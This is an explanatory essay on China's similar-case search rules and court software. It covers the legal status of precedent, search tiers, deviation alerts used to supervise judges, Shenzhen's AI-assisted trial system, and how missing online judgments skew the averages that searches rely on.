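# How similar-case search systems affect judges' decisions and the correction of past errors

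## What a similar-case search is and why courts want one

A similar-case search finds past judgments that resemble a pending case in their facts, disputed issues or applicable law. A judge may type a query, or software may compare the case file with a database and suggest past judgments automatically. Courts want the search so that similar cases have similar outcomes. In China, where the practice is called *lei'an jiansuo*, judges have had to run a search in certain kinds of case since 2020. *Automating Fairness?* (Stern, Liebman and colleagues, 2021) describes Chinese courts as leading the world in using automated pattern analysis to monitor judges and standardise decisions.

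Suppose a judge has to sentence a robber, and nobody disputes the facts or the guilt. The judge still has to choose the number of months, and the criminal code allows a wide range. The judge's screen shows six past robbery judgments, each with the sentence the court imposed.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process*, tested almost exactly this situation using a real robbery case in which the court had imposed 42 months. In place of judges, they recruited 94 people with postgraduate training in criminal law, most of whom had passed China's national judicial exam. Each participant read the facts and the law, saw six past cases and proposed a sentence. The researchers chose the six from thirty similar cases, which they had ranked by sentence and divided into the lightest, middle and heaviest ten. Some participants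 saw three of the lightest and three of the middle cases, others saw three of the middle and three of the heaviest, and a control group saw two from each set. Any of these selections could pass as an honest set of search results.

The six judgments can make the robber's sentence fairer, because a judge who has seldom sentenced a robbery learns what other courts do, and the sentence depends less on which judge happened to get the case. They can also repeat past errors. The six courts may have misread the statute or given in to a local official, and the search results don't mark which judgments are mistaken. In an extreme example, Sixth Tone's *Ordering the Courts* (2020) reports a Chinese legal blogger's allegation that since 2016 at least 20 courts had cited a nonexistent opinion of the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court. Some of the judges may have found it through a general search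 engine such as Baidu. If so, a false entry would have spread through busy people's searches, which is not quite the same as courts copying one another.

### Precedent, binding and persuasive

A precedent is a past decision that a court treats as a reason to decide a later, similar case the same way. People who come to think a past decision was wrong usually just decide differently the next time, but courts in many countries do not feel free to do that.

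The weight of a past decision depends on why it counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes theoretical from practical authority. A decision has theoretical authority when there is good reason to think the court got the law right, for example because the judges were able or the lawyers argued the point thoroughly. A later judge who becomes convinced that the court got it wrong has no reason to follow such a decision. A decision has practical authority when it is itself part of the law, so what the court held is the law because the court held it. Lawyers draw roughly the same contrast with the words "persuasive" and "binding".

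In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, courts must follow a binding precedent even if they think it is wrong. A court can distinguish the earlier case, which means declining to follow it because a relevant fact differs. A court with the power to do so can also overrule it, which means declaring that it no longer counts, but lower courts cannot overrule higher ones. Only a ruling on a disputed point of law is binding, and most cases depend on who did what. In *The Queen v Pham* (2015), the High Court of Australia, also a common-law court, treated it as settled that a sentence in itself creates no binding precedent, so the robber's 42-month sentence would not bind other courts there either.

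In civil-law countries such as Germany, France and China, judges must base their decisions on comprehensive written codes. Past judgments are officially persuasive at most, but they can help a judge interpret a vague article of the code, as a writer in Sixth Tone points out, and they save the judge from starting from scratch.

It is less clear how far this difference goes in practice. In *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021), 299 judges from seven common-law and civil-law countries had up to 55 minutes to decide the same international criminal appeal. The judges' use of the documents and their written reasons varied by country, but the differences did not follow the divide between common law and civil law. The study used one unfamiliar case in a laboratory, so it provides little evidence about how judges treat the precedents of their own courts. Still, it gives a reason not to assume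 that a Chinese judge ignores past cases because textbook descriptions of civil law give them no role.

### "Different judgments for the same case"

China's similar-case search is a response to complaints of *tong'an bu tong pan*, "different judgments for the same case". *Why China Establishes Guiding Case System and Similar Case Retrieval System?* (China Justice Observer, 2020) summarises a 2020 article in which two Supreme People's Court judges, Liu Shude and Hu Jixian, set out the causes. They say that statutes are abstract and general, with gaps, vague passages and provisions that lag behind events. Judges also understand the law differently, some need better professional skills, and courts supervise too weakly to keep judges' discretion in check.

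An earlier article by Hu Yunteng, Luo Dongchuan and others, which introduced the 2010 reforms, also listed as causes uneven economic development across the country and possible interference in cases by local authorities.

Chinese judges have uneven training for historical reasons. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) reports that former military officers presided over most courts for the first thirty years of Communist rule. Many had little formal schooling and no legal education before they took the post. The great majority of newer judges have law degrees.

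A search helps with some of these causes more than others. When a statute is vague, past judgments show how other courts filled the gap, and inexperienced judges can learn from them. But a search can also spread the effects of local interference. A judgment that an official influenced looks like any other in the database, so a judge in another province may follow it without being under any pressure.

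According to a commentary on the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, people in China worry more about courts contradicting each other at the same time than about courts contradicting a judgment from long ago, because the court system is supposed to act as a single body. Under a doctrine of precedent, the priority is nearly reversed, since the earlier decision is itself the reason for deciding the same way now. If the commentary is right, Chinese courts look up old cases mainly to stay consistent with one another, and age alone gives a judgment little authority.

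The Supreme People's Court opened a new curated case database in February 2024. Its stated purpose, according to Caixin's *China's Top Court Launches Database to Help Judges Make More Uniform Decisions* (2024), was again to stop judges from ruling differently in similar cases.

### From a ban on citation to the smart court

For decades, Chinese judges who relied on a past case were not supposed to say so in their judgments. The Supreme People's Court began to print selected decisions in its official Gazette in 1985. A year later it told lower courts not to directly cite even its own opinions and replies on points of law. Its 2009 rules on citation tell judges to base their judgments on laws, regulations and other normative documents, and do not mention past cases. Liu and colleagues, who trace this history, acknowledge that the Chinese verb for "cite" may cover only the legal basis of a judgment,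 which would leave judges free to mention a case in their reasoning. They prefer the stricter reading, partly because a 2016 notice on how to write civil judgments lists what the reasoning may cite, and ordinary past cases are not on the list.

China's reasons for avoiding case law were political as much as legal. The power to interpret statutes belongs to the standing committee of the national legislature. In 1981 the committee allowed the Supreme People's Court to issue "judicial interpretations", which are general rules adopted outside any particular dispute. Case law would have spread law-making among thousands of judges, which officials associated with a judiciary independent of the Communist Party.

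Chinese judges consulted past cases anyway. The high court in Tianjin started a scheme in 2002 to publish selected local decisions for its judges to consult, and judges told the American scholars Benjamin Liebman and Tim Wu in 2005 and 2006 that they had been using past cases for guidance since the early 2000s. Surveys suggested otherwise. Of 130 judges surveyed in Guangdong province in 2004, 52.3% said past cases barely influenced their decisions, and another 9.8% said they had no influence. In Sichuan, nearly half of 663 judges agreed that China is not a case-law country and that judges need not and should not turn to prior cases. Liu and colleagues distrust these answers, with some reason, because judges may have felt they were not supposed to use past cases.

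The Supreme People's Court made its exception in November 2010 with the Guiding Cases, decisions that it selects and edits and that lower courts must "consult and follow" in similar cases. There were only 92 by the end of 2017. Judges are to follow the court's summary of the rule rather than the full decision. They may quote the summary in their reasoning but not as the legal basis of the judgment. The court spokesman who announced the system repeated that judges should cite no other cases.

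In 2013 the court opened China Judgments Online, a public database of judgments from courts at every level, which provided the raw material for a search engine. It held more than 40 million documents by the end of 2017 and, according to Sixth Tone, 98.9 million by August 2020. China Daily reports that it had received more than 20 billion visits by 2018. The court seems to have built it more to be open with the public and tighten control over lower courts than to give judges a library. But judges could now look up how hundreds of other courts had dealt with the same article of the code.

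Chinese courts wanted similar-case search because of a change in how they supervised their judges. Under the old system, a judge's superiors reviewed and approved a judgment before the judge could issue it, which left room for interference. Reforms that began in 2014 abolished this, on the principle that whoever hears a case should decide it and answer for the decision. Meng Yu and Guodong Du, who founded China Justice Observer, write in The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* that some courts that had dropped the approvals found their judges deciding similar cases differently, and the Supreme People's Court wanted a substitute. It told judges to refer to similar cases, and told court leaders to step in where a judgment conflicted with an earlier one from the same court or a higher one. Almost from the start, then, the search was used to oversee judges as well as to help them.

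The software arrived with the "smart court" programme, a national effort to digitise filing, case files, hearings and the analysis of court data. According to the English edition of *中国法院信息化发展报告* (2017), a report on court technology, the Beijing courts' platform offered similar cases both when a judge searched for them and by automatic "push". A national push system was launched on 5 January 2018 at a ceremony attended by managers from Baidu and a state electronics group, according to the Supreme People's Court's *China further promotes smart court construction* (2018). Some courts also tried out deviation alerts, which automatically warn a judge's superiors when a judgment differs markedly from the outcomes of similar cases. In early reviews, judges told Meng and Du that the pushed cases were often not similar enough to be useful, and that the systems suited new judges better than experienced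 ones. Stern and colleagues add that the data were incomplete and the algorithms often untested. In February 2019, China Justice Observer reports, the Supreme People's Court included compulsory search in its new five-year reform plan.

In *Towards Smarter and Fairer Justice?*, a review of Chinese scholarship on smart courts, Papagianneas finds four ideas guiding the debate: efficiency, consistency, transparency together with supervision, and fairness. Similar-case search is aimed most directly at consistency, which is also the hardest of the four to define.

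### Three meanings of consistency

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the court in a common-law judgment states the facts, identifies the disputed question of law, reasons about it, rules on it and announces who wins. Two judgments can match in their result, ruling or reasoning without matching in all three.

Consistency of outcome means that similar cases end the same way, while consistency of rule means that courts apply the same legal rule. If two courts both hold that a confession shortens a sentence, a robber who confessed might get 36 months and one who did not might get 42. Their sentences differ because the courts apply the same rule. Two courts can also reach the same sentence by different rules. One might take a robber's confession into account and impose 42 months, while another ignores the confession but imposes 42 months because the robber took little money.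 A table of sentences would not reveal that these two courts disagree about the law.

In *Hili v The Queen* (2010), a tax fraud case, the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, rejected a "norm" described by the court below, under which offenders serve 60 to 66% of their sentence before release. The High Court wanted consistency in how judges apply the relevant legal principles. It said judges should look at why earlier courts had imposed their sentences as well as what those sentences were.

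In *Pham*, five years later, a judge did something close to a similar-case search by hand. A courier had brought 577.1 grams of pure heroin into Melbourne and been sentenced to eight and a half years. On appeal, the presiding judge tabulated 32 appeal decisions on drug couriers, plotted sentence against quantity and found the sentence well outside the usual range in the state of Victoria. The appeal court cut it to six years, but the High Court set that decision aside. The High Court objected that the presiding judge had preferred Victorian practice to that of the country as a whole. It also objected to the method, calling numerical tables and graphs of past sentences unhelpful. It held that judges must consult comparable cases as "yardsticks", but that the range of sentences in those cases is not necessarily the correct range.

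Consistency of reasons goes further, requiring courts to apply the same rule on the same grounds. This starts to matter when a new kind of case arises. In a famous British case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The result does not settle whether the rule covers only drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless, and the ruling may not either. A later judge deciding a case about an injury from a badly made tool has to read the reasoning to find out how far the rule reaches.

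Software handles these three kinds of consistency very unevenly. Prison terms are easy to extract and compare, and deviation alerts work on outcomes. It is much harder to extract from a text whether two courts read the same article in the same way and for the same reasons, and a judge who skims six judgments for their sentences will not notice this. Decisions that are consistent in all three ways can still be wrong, since seven courts can impose the same sentence for the same bad reason, based on the same misreading of the code.

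## When Chinese judges must search and what they must do with the results

The Supreme People's Court made the compulsory search in the 2019 reform plan a national rule on 27 July 2020, when it issued its Guiding Opinions on similar-case search. The fourteen articles took effect four days later "for trial implementation". Susan Finder, who runs the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, explains in *Supreme People’s Court’s new guidance on similar case search* (2020) that the Opinions are guidance, not a judicial interpretation. They put many existing court practices into writing and add some new duties.

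### When a search is compulsory

A judge does not have to search in every case. The Library of Congress's *China* (2020), which summarises the Opinions article by article, lists four situations that call for a search:

1. Someone proposes to send the case to the court's specialised judges' meeting, which gives advice, or to its adjudication committee, the court's highest decision-making body.
2. The rule for deciding the case is unclear, or courts have not yet settled on one.
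3. The court's president or a division head, using their powers of supervision, orders a search.
4. Other circumstances call for one.

The judge who has to sentence the robber would probably not have to search. Nobody disputes the facts, the criminal code covers robbery, and the case does not need to go to a judges' meeting. Only an order from a superior or the vague last item on the list would make a search compulsory. So the Opinions mainly concern cases where the law is unclear, although software compares criminal sentences most easily.

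The Supreme People's Court left routine cases out of the search requirement because judges have too little time, according to China Justice Observer's *When Should Chinese Judges Retrieve Similar Cases?* (2020). Some local courts had gone further. For example, Beijing's high court told judges in December 2019 to search in all ordinary civil cases, according to a commentary by the law firm Han Kun (2020). Han Kun concludes that the Supreme People's Court preferred to let individual courts decide how much to search.

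### Which cases come first

Under Article 1, a similar case is one with a judgment already in force that resembles the pending case in basic facts, disputed points, questions of law "and so on". The Chinese text separates these with commas, so it is unclear whether one resemblance is enough. The Library of Congress translates the list with an "or", which covers a great many cases. Xu and Ye, lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, note that the Opinions leave it to the judge in charge to decide whether a search result is similar. The same judge is responsible for the accuracy of the search.

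Article 4 sets the order in which judges search. The last column below uses the labels of the judges Liu Shude and Hu Jixian, whose article on the Opinions is summarised by China Justice Observer.

| Tier | Past decisions | Past three years first? | What the judge does with them | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guiding Cases | No | Must consult and follow | Obvious |
| 2 | Typical cases published by the Supreme People's Court, and its own judgments | Yes | May refer to | Implicit, strong |
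| 3 | Cases published for reference by the high court of the same province, and its own judgments | Yes | May refer to | Implicit, strong |
| 4 | Judgments of the court one level up and of the judge's own court | Yes | May refer to | Implicit, weak |

"Typical cases" are edited examples that the Supreme People's Court publishes to illustrate a policy or legal point. The provincial cases in the third row are not the national reference cases introduced with the People's Courts Case Database in 2024.

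A judge who finds a similar case in one tier may skip the tiers below it, though the judge can keep looking. Suppose a county judge in Sichuan has to decide whether a loan clause is valid and finds a Supreme People's Court judgment that upholds such a clause. The judge may stop there and never learn that Sichuan's high court has been striking such clauses down, or why.

The tiers also stop at the provincial border, so the same Sichuan judge has no duty to look at decisions of the high court in neighbouring Yunnan. Jiang Guohua and Sun Qiwei (2024), in a study of regional differences in sentencing, take this as a sign that the Supreme People's Court accepts that judgments differ between regions. That is odd in a rule against "different judgments for the same case", but it fits a country where courts in rich and poor provinces view the theft of the same sum differently.

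Practice also goes beyond the written order. A few days after the Opinions came out, Yu Tongzhi, a senior criminal judge who helps edit the criminal divisions' own case journal, wrote that the cases in that journal were undoubtedly the first choice for criminal matters. Finder reports the remark in *How “Case Law” Works in the Chinese Courts*, published on Supreme People's Court Monitor, and thinks that such collections keep their special authority.

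The preference for cases from the past three years applies to everything except Guiding Cases. China Justice Observer says the preference exists because the search is meant to supply timely answers to new questions. The preference also pushes older rulings, including bad ones, down the list, though a later ruling that repeats one counts as recent.

If the search finds similar cases that contradict one another, Article 11 refers the conflict to a procedure that the Supreme People's Court set up in October 2019, so the judge is not supposed to settle it alone. Xu and Ye describe this procedure as reporting the issue to a designated division of that court for direction.

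### "Consult and follow" and "may refer to"

Under the Opinions, judges "should" *canzhao* Guiding Cases, which means consulting them and acting in line with them. They "may" *cankao* all other cases, which means consulting them and giving them whatever weight they merit. English translations blur the two verbs. The Library of Congress uses "refer to" for Guiding Cases, while the Supreme People's Court's English summary, *SPC issues guidance on case retrieval for consistency in legal decisions* (2020), uses "comply."

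A judge who finds a Guiding Case first compares the basic facts and the legal question. If both match, the judge decides in line with the Guiding Case and quotes it as a reason. The judge can distinguish the case if a relevant fact differs. The judge also need not follow it if it conflicts with a later statute or judicial interpretation, or if a newer Guiding Case has replaced it. A judge's belief that the Guiding Case is wrong is not a listed exception.

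Judges can decline to follow any other similar case they think is wrong. Liu and Hu still describe these cases as having implicit binding force, because the higher court that decided the earlier case may hear the appeal in the current one. On their account, judges feel pressure to follow a provincial high court because it might reverse them, whatever the quality of its reasoning.

The two verbs also affect how judges must respond to the parties. If a party or prosecutor relies on a Guiding Case, the judge must state in the judgment whether the court followed it and why. For other cases, the judge may respond by "clarification and other means", such as a remark at the hearing. Finder suspected in 2020 that judges would mostly respond orally, to reduce their own risk. Han Xiao'an (2024), who works at the intermediate court in Suzhou, notes in *The Procedure and Method for Judges to Respond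 to Similar Cases* that parties submit these ordinary cases most often, and that there are no rules on how judges should handle them. Han proposes that each side submit a limited number, that the parties argue over whether they are really similar, and that the judge then give reasons in the judgment.

The judge describes the search in the trial report or in a separate search report and files it with the case. The description covers the platform, time, method and results of the search, the main points of the similar cases, and how the judge used them. Trial reports are confidential, so the parties cannot read the judge's account of the search, though the judge's superiors can. As Finder points out, the parties can still test it indirectly by submitting cases of their own and seeing how the judge responds.

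### The 2021 measures and the 2024 database rules

On 30 November 2021 the Supreme People's Court issued Implementing Measures, mainly for its own work. *PRC Supreme People's Court Enacts New Document to Unify Standards* (2021), by the law firm CMS, lists nine situations in which judges must now search. The new situations include significant, difficult or sensitive cases, disputes with many parties that may affect social stability, and cases whose outcome might conflict with an earlier ruling of the court. Judges must also search when someone reports that the judge has broken the law in the trial, when prosecutors protest against a judgment, or when a party submits a Guiding Case or a ruling of the Supreme People's Court.

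The Measures require more searches, but each is narrower and need only cover Guiding Cases and the court's own judgments. If the judges hearing a case want an outcome that is inconsistent with a Guiding Case or the court's earlier rulings, or that would create a new standard, they must take it to the specialised judges' meeting or the judicial committee. A panel that thinks an earlier ruling was mistaken can therefore say so, but it must first persuade colleagues and superiors.

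The next change came with the curated People's Courts Case Database, whose Work Procedures date from May 2024 and which held 5,216 reference cases by 23 December 2025. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Firm Guiding Hand of the Supreme People’s Court and Administrative Cases*, judges must search the database whenever they carry out a similar-case search. On this reading, the situations listed in 2020 still determine who has to search. Zhou Jiahai and colleagues (2024), who belong to the Supreme People's Court's own case team, write more broadly that courts at all levels should search the database when they hear cases and should decide with reference to the similar cases in it, which would require nearly every judge to search.

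A reference case ranks below a Guiding Case and above all other cases, which puts it between the first two tiers set in 2020. Judges may not use it as the legal basis of a judgment. Finder thinks they may draw on it in their reasoning, apparently without citing it, but Han reads the Procedures as requiring judges to explain in the judgment whether they followed it. Judges' use of the database also counts in their performance evaluations.

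Since July 2023 the Supreme People's Court has run a Court Answers Platform, where judges ask higher courts legal questions. It had received over 650,000 questions by the end of August 2024. At a forum that month, judges said that any case going to senior court leaders for review, or to the specialised judges' meeting, now had to come with a report on what the Case Database and the Answers Platform contained. Finder expects a new version of the 2020 Opinions to cover both the database and the platform. In her account of the typical cases issued at the end of 2025, she still referred readers to the 2020 text.

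### Deviation alerts

In an ordinary search, the judge looks for past cases before deciding. A deviation alert comes later, when software compares the judge's draft with those cases. The Supreme People's Court endorsed such alerts early. *Yang Wanming's speech at the Fourth China-Singapore Legal and Judicial Roundtable* (Yang, 2021) listed "early warning of judgment deviation" and the automatic push of similar cases among the Court's tools for unifying standards.

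Courts publish little about how the comparison works, but a research prototype illustrates the general approach. *人工智能辅助法官决策研究*, a Chinese study of AI assistance in sentencing, used 460,486 records from China Judgments Online to train a neural network that predicts the sentence in a case. The researchers then measured how far each actual sentence was from its prediction and flagged the outliers. Deviations were most common in three offences: trading in obscene material, harbouring offenders and misappropriating funds. Legal experts reviewed two of the flagged judgments to check whether they were real anomalies, a small sample for a dataset of that size.

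Such a system uses the consensus of existing judgments as its benchmark. If most courts have been punishing an offence too harshly, the software will predict a harsh sentence, so a correct sentence will trigger an alert and one that repeats the common error will not.

A warning's effect depends greatly on who receives it. If only the judge sees it, it is a prompt to think again. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026), a University of Cologne blog post, describes a stronger version in which software compares drafts with earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, and judges who depart from them must justify this to the court's leaders before proceeding. The post calls this a presumption against independent reasoning. It also quotes judges in one Jiangsu court who spoke of "multiple-choice justice", though they were describing a platform that drafts whole judgments, not the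 alerts.

The best-documented warning systems do something slightly different, since they look for sensitive cases as well as unusual outcomes. Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, examined two that the authorities had held up as models. The first belongs to the intermediate court in Yibin, a city in Sichuan. Its software screens new cases and flags four types for court leaders:

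- group disputes that may affect social stability;
- difficult cases with a significant impact on society;
- cases that may conflict with a decision of the same court or a higher one;
- cases in which someone has reported the judge for a violation.

A Yibin court leader can't ignore a warning, because the platform also records a failure to respond. The leader must choose from a fixed list of measures, such as reading the file, attending the hearing, having the judge report on progress, or even replacing the judge. The list also includes sending the judge relevant past decisions. Some warnings also go to the court one level up, which may take over the supervision. A leader who disagrees with the ruling cannot change it, but must put the case before the judges' meeting or the adjudication committee.

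The second system, in Jiangxi province, flags the same four types. It also compares first-instance and appeal rulings whenever an appeal court changes a judgment or sends it back. The lower judge gets an automatic notice and may object online. The Jiangxi court admits in its own report that lower judges were reluctant to object, and that appeal judges disliked it when they did. Papagianneas cautions that court officials wrote both reports about projects their superiors had chosen to praise, and that the reports describe how the systems ought to work but not how judges behave under them.

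Shanghai's courts also began with supervision. According to a tender document from the courts, their "digital court" started in 2023 with small programs that warn of flaws in cases, and the courts now want to extend it to helping judges decide. Comparison with past outcomes seems to have developed more slowly. In 2024, Xiao Kai and colleagues, from the court in Shanghai's Hongkou district, were still recommending that a deviation-warning system be added to the platforms that push similar cases.

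### A tool for uniform law or for supervising judges

The official aims of the search rules, given in the first sentence of the 2020 Opinions, are to unify the application of law and raise the credibility of the courts. On this view, searching helps the judge, and it also helps the litigant, who should be able to expect the same law in every courtroom.

Papagianneas sees the technology mainly as a means of supervision. The 2014 reforms took away court leaders' power to approve judgments but left them responsible for politically sensitive cases, and many then avoided intervening for fear of being accused of interference. The software solves this problem by picking out the cases, listing the measures leaders may take and recording those they use. It also protects judges to some degree, because a leader who has to act through the platform leaves a record. Papagianneas calls the result a "digital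 iron cage", in which the party-state can intervene in the cases it cares about and leave the rest to ordinary law.

Court software can increase control over judges even when nobody designed it for that purpose. Papagianneas (2021), in *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems*, compares Yibin's platform with an earlier Jiangxi product, the "judge e-assistant". Jiangxi built it to lighten judges' workload. It sorts files, drafts documents and suggests similar cases without being asked, but it also records every decision along the way, and managers can use those records later. Both courts ended up with more oversight and less discretion for judges.

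The law professor Donald Clarke reached a related view from the search rules alone. He wrote that the practice looked like "a bureaucratic machine striving for error reduction", and cited the three-year preference as evidence. He also asked why court staff do so much of the searching when lawyers could do it at their clients' expense, leaving a suspicious judge only to check the cases they cited. He inferred that the courts do not welcome the lawyers' help.

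Yuan Ye, whose article on the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor had prompted these comments, mostly agreed in a reply the blog also published. He wrote that administrative consistency was arguably the dominant motive, ahead of any respect for precedent. But he attributed the lawyers' absence to other causes. Chinese law schools have taught theory through lectures, with little use of cases, and most lawyers never learned to search for cases. Judges also run the proceedings and often ignore what lawyers bring, so lawyers gain little by searching.

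The two readings are compatible, and China Justice Observer's *SPC Further Regulates Similar Case Retrieval System* (2022) names both as purposes. The rules support the supervision reading more than the official account suggests. A superior's order has been a ground for a search since 2020, and the grounds added in 2021 include, almost word for word, the four types of case that court leaders must supervise. One of these grounds is a complaint against the judge, which would be hard to explain if uniform law were the only aim.

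Chinese writers disagree about whether monitoring judges inside the court is a problem. Jia Yu (2024), in *论数字法院* ("On Digital Courts"), welcomes continuous quality review and risk warnings, provided that judges still make the decisions. Fan Chuanming (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, compares the judge's position to a panopticon, a prison in which a guard can see every cell. Fan worries that judges who know their superiors can see each step will settle for uniformity of form. This possibility is the more troubling one for the correction of errors, because a judge who follows similar cases does not have to explain doing so.

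### Shenzhen's system

The newest software changes where past cases enter a judgment. Shenzhen's courts launched an AI-assisted trial system on 28 June 2024 after working on it for a year with a private company. The intermediate court released eleven judges full time for the project. By mid-2026 the system had assisted in more than 600,000 cases, according to *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (Yicai, 2026), an interview with Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who has followed the project from the start. The system first handled civil and commercial cases and now also handles criminal and administrative ones.

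The system is built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of writing to produce text. The developers tuned it for legal work on statutes, judicial interpretations, scholarship, questions and answers from the Court Answers Platform, and judgments from China Judgments Online and the People's Courts Case Database. Liu describes three main functions: summarising the facts and identifying the disputed issues, suggesting questions for the hearing, and drafting the reasoning of the judgment. In 2026 the courts added an agent that plans its own steps to answer a judge's questions about the case file.

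None of these is a list of similar cases. Past judgments shape the model during training, and the judge sees their influence as fluent paragraphs without case numbers. While drafting, the system searches an official legal database to avoid inventing law. Liu says this is easier in China because past cases can't appear in a judgment's reasoning. Judges must in fact quote a Guiding Case there when they follow one, but Liu's claim still suggests that the system mostly retrieves statutes. The search report of 2020, which covers the platform, method and results, was meant for a judge who looks cases up, and it has no obvious place for a case that influenced the draft through training.

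Judges in Shenzhen first reach a provisional decision, then have the model write reasons for it, and then revise the text. This order is a partial safeguard because the model does not propose the outcome. But Liu warns that a model that always supplies well-organised arguments for the judge's first view may reinforce a mistake the judge would have noticed when writing the reasons alone. Liu and fellow researchers call this an "echo of bias", and Liu stresses that there is not yet enough evidence for it.

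Yicai contrasts Shenzhen's assistant with Shanghai's model, which focuses on catching errors, and Suzhou's, which breaks cases into standard elements. Shenzhen's is the one that is spreading, and the Supreme People's Court has built its functions into the national case-handling platform. In September 2026, *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), a report by 百姓关注 from a Guizhou television channel, described pilots in 23 courts across 11 provinces, with a gradual national rollout to follow.

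The limits on such systems are mostly general principles rather than detailed rules. A 2022 opinion of the Supreme People's Court bars AI from deciding in a judge's place and allows its output only as a reference for trial work or the supervision of trials. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that the court's president, Zhang Jun, warned the national legislature in March 2026 that reliance on algorithms could compromise fairness. His work report also called for developing AI-assisted trial systems actively but prudently, so long as they only assist.

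## Which past cases the search finds and how it ranks them

A judge who follows every search rule can still find only the judgments that courts have uploaded to the database, and may read only the few that the software ranks highest.

### What is missing from China Judgments Online

China Judgments Online, the public database, held more than 166 million judgments in July 2026. It is hard to tell how many are missing, because Chinese courts do not systematically publish the number of cases each court decides. *Missing Cases in China's Courts*, by Wu and Yang, describes how a team from several American universities estimated the totals. Each division of a court numbers its cases every year in the order they come in, so the team could roughly work out a division's caseload from the case numbers on its published judgments.

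Statisticians used the same method in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from the serial numbers of captured tanks. If *k* judgments are online and the highest case number among them is *m*, the estimated total is

N = m + m/k − 1

China Data Lab's *Missing Cases in China's Courts* illustrates the estimate with seven judgments from one division, numbered 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 10 and 11. The formula gives 11 + 11/7 − 1 = 11.6, so the division probably had about twelve cases, five of which are missing. The team checked its estimates against 110 known totals, collected by hand from court work reports and from internal statistics for Henan province. The median error was 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for civil and administrative ones, small enough to trust the broad pattern.

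From 2013 to 2018, courts published about 68% of their criminal cases, 57% of their administrative cases (which often pit citizens against government agencies) and 40% of their civil cases. Wu and Yang attribute part of the difference to privacy, especially in family and mediated disputes, and suspect that political sensitivity also contributes, above all in administrative cases. Many coastal provinces published a larger share than western ones, and the records for Xinjiang and Tibet are often very sparse. A national average of past sentences therefore overrepresents the coast, which matters because sentencing differs between regions.

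Even these shares overstate how many full judgments are available, because the team counts a case if any record of it exists. He Haibo, a law professor at Tsinghua University, gave figures for 2017 in a talk that appears in English in Pekingnology's *Tsinghua law professors call for renewing open access to China's court judgments* (2023). Courts had put something online for about 63% of that year's cases, but the share was close to 50% without entries that gave little more than a case number and a date. He Haibo also looked for the original judgments behind the Guiding Cases. Courts had published nothing for 37% of them and only some of the documents for another 35%, so a judge often couldn't compare the Supreme People's Court's edited version with the original.

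Courts uploaded far fewer documents from 2021 on, but uploads have partly recovered since 2024. The yearly figures below come from He Haibo's talk, Caixin's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026), an official count in Global Times' *Over 8.1 million new judgment documents published online in Jan-Nov in 2024* (2024), and the Supreme People's Court's March 2026 work report to the national legislature.

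| Year | Documents uploaded (millions) | Where the count appears |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 19.2 | Caixin |
| 2021 | 16.7 | Pekingnology |
| 2022 | 8.9 or 10.4 | Pekingnology; Caixin |
| 2023 | about 5.1 | Caixin |
| January–November 2024 | more than 8.1 | Global Times |
| 2025 | 11.0 | Work report |

The two counts for 2022 may differ because courts keep adding and removing documents, so the total depends on the date of the count. Large gaps remain despite the recovery. Chinese courts concluded about 25.7 million cases in 2025, excluding enforcement of earlier judgments. Even if each document uploaded that year had come from a different one of those cases, more than half of the cases would have had no document online.

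Few criminal or administrative judgments from 2022 could be found online. According to a rough calculation in the South China Morning Post, courts posted about 76% of their criminal judgments from 2018 but only 8.3% of those from 2022. Of more than 670,000 administrative cases that courts concluded in 2022, He Haibo found 854 online, or about one in 780.

Judgments also disappeared after publication. ChinaFile cites a media report that officials took down at least 11 million cases over three months in early 2021, as part of a "migration", though they may have reposted some. Wu and Yang report that more than 600,000 criminal judgments disappeared between 2020 and 2021. In *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts*, Liebman, Stern and colleagues (2023) studied the deletions using the 42 million cases that courts had published between 2014 and September 2018, and concluded that officials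 had probably acted on a range of overlapping and often ad hoc concerns. Nobody can correct a judge's search for gaps that follow no known rule, so in this respect ad hoc deletions are worse than a deliberate policy would be.

The Supreme People's Court has defended publishing fewer judgments. In a statement that Pekingnology translated, it argued that the law entitles the public to see judgments but does not require courts to put them all on one website. Lao Dongyan, another Tsinghua law professor, pointed out that publication had revealed many cases in which similar offences received different judgments, and doubted that hiding them would restore trust in the courts.

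Judges may be able to search more past cases than the public can. In November 2022 the Supreme People's Court told all courts to upload their effective judgments since 1 January 2021 to an internal database that only court staff can open. If a court's search tool uses this database, the judge may be missing few cases from after 2021, while the defence lawyer may be missing a great many and cannot check whether the judge's list is typical. Software trained partly on the public database, such as Shenzhen's trial system, is still affected by the gaps in that database.

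### How missing judgments shift an average

Suppose ten courts have decided cases very similar to the robber's. One acquitted the defendant, and the others imposed sentences of 18, 24, 36, 36, 42, 42, 48, 54 and 60 months. If the acquittal counts as zero, the average is 360 ÷ 10 = 36 months.

Now suppose the acquittal and the two lightest sentences never went online. The judge finds seven cases, with an average of 318 ÷ 7 = 45.4 months. A draft sentence of 42 months is six months above the true average but looks more than three months too lenient. The median, or middle value, rises only from 39 to 42 months, so a deviation alert based on medians would be less sensitive to a few missing cases than one based on averages.

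Acquittals are too rare in China to change most averages. Courts acquitted 294 defendants in 2025, according to the work report, while they sentenced 231,000 people for drunk driving alone. Weak prosecutions more often end with prosecutors withdrawing the charges, which courts allowed for 1,235 people that year. Software that averages prison terms would leave out both the acquitted defendants and those whose charges were withdrawn, even if every document were online.

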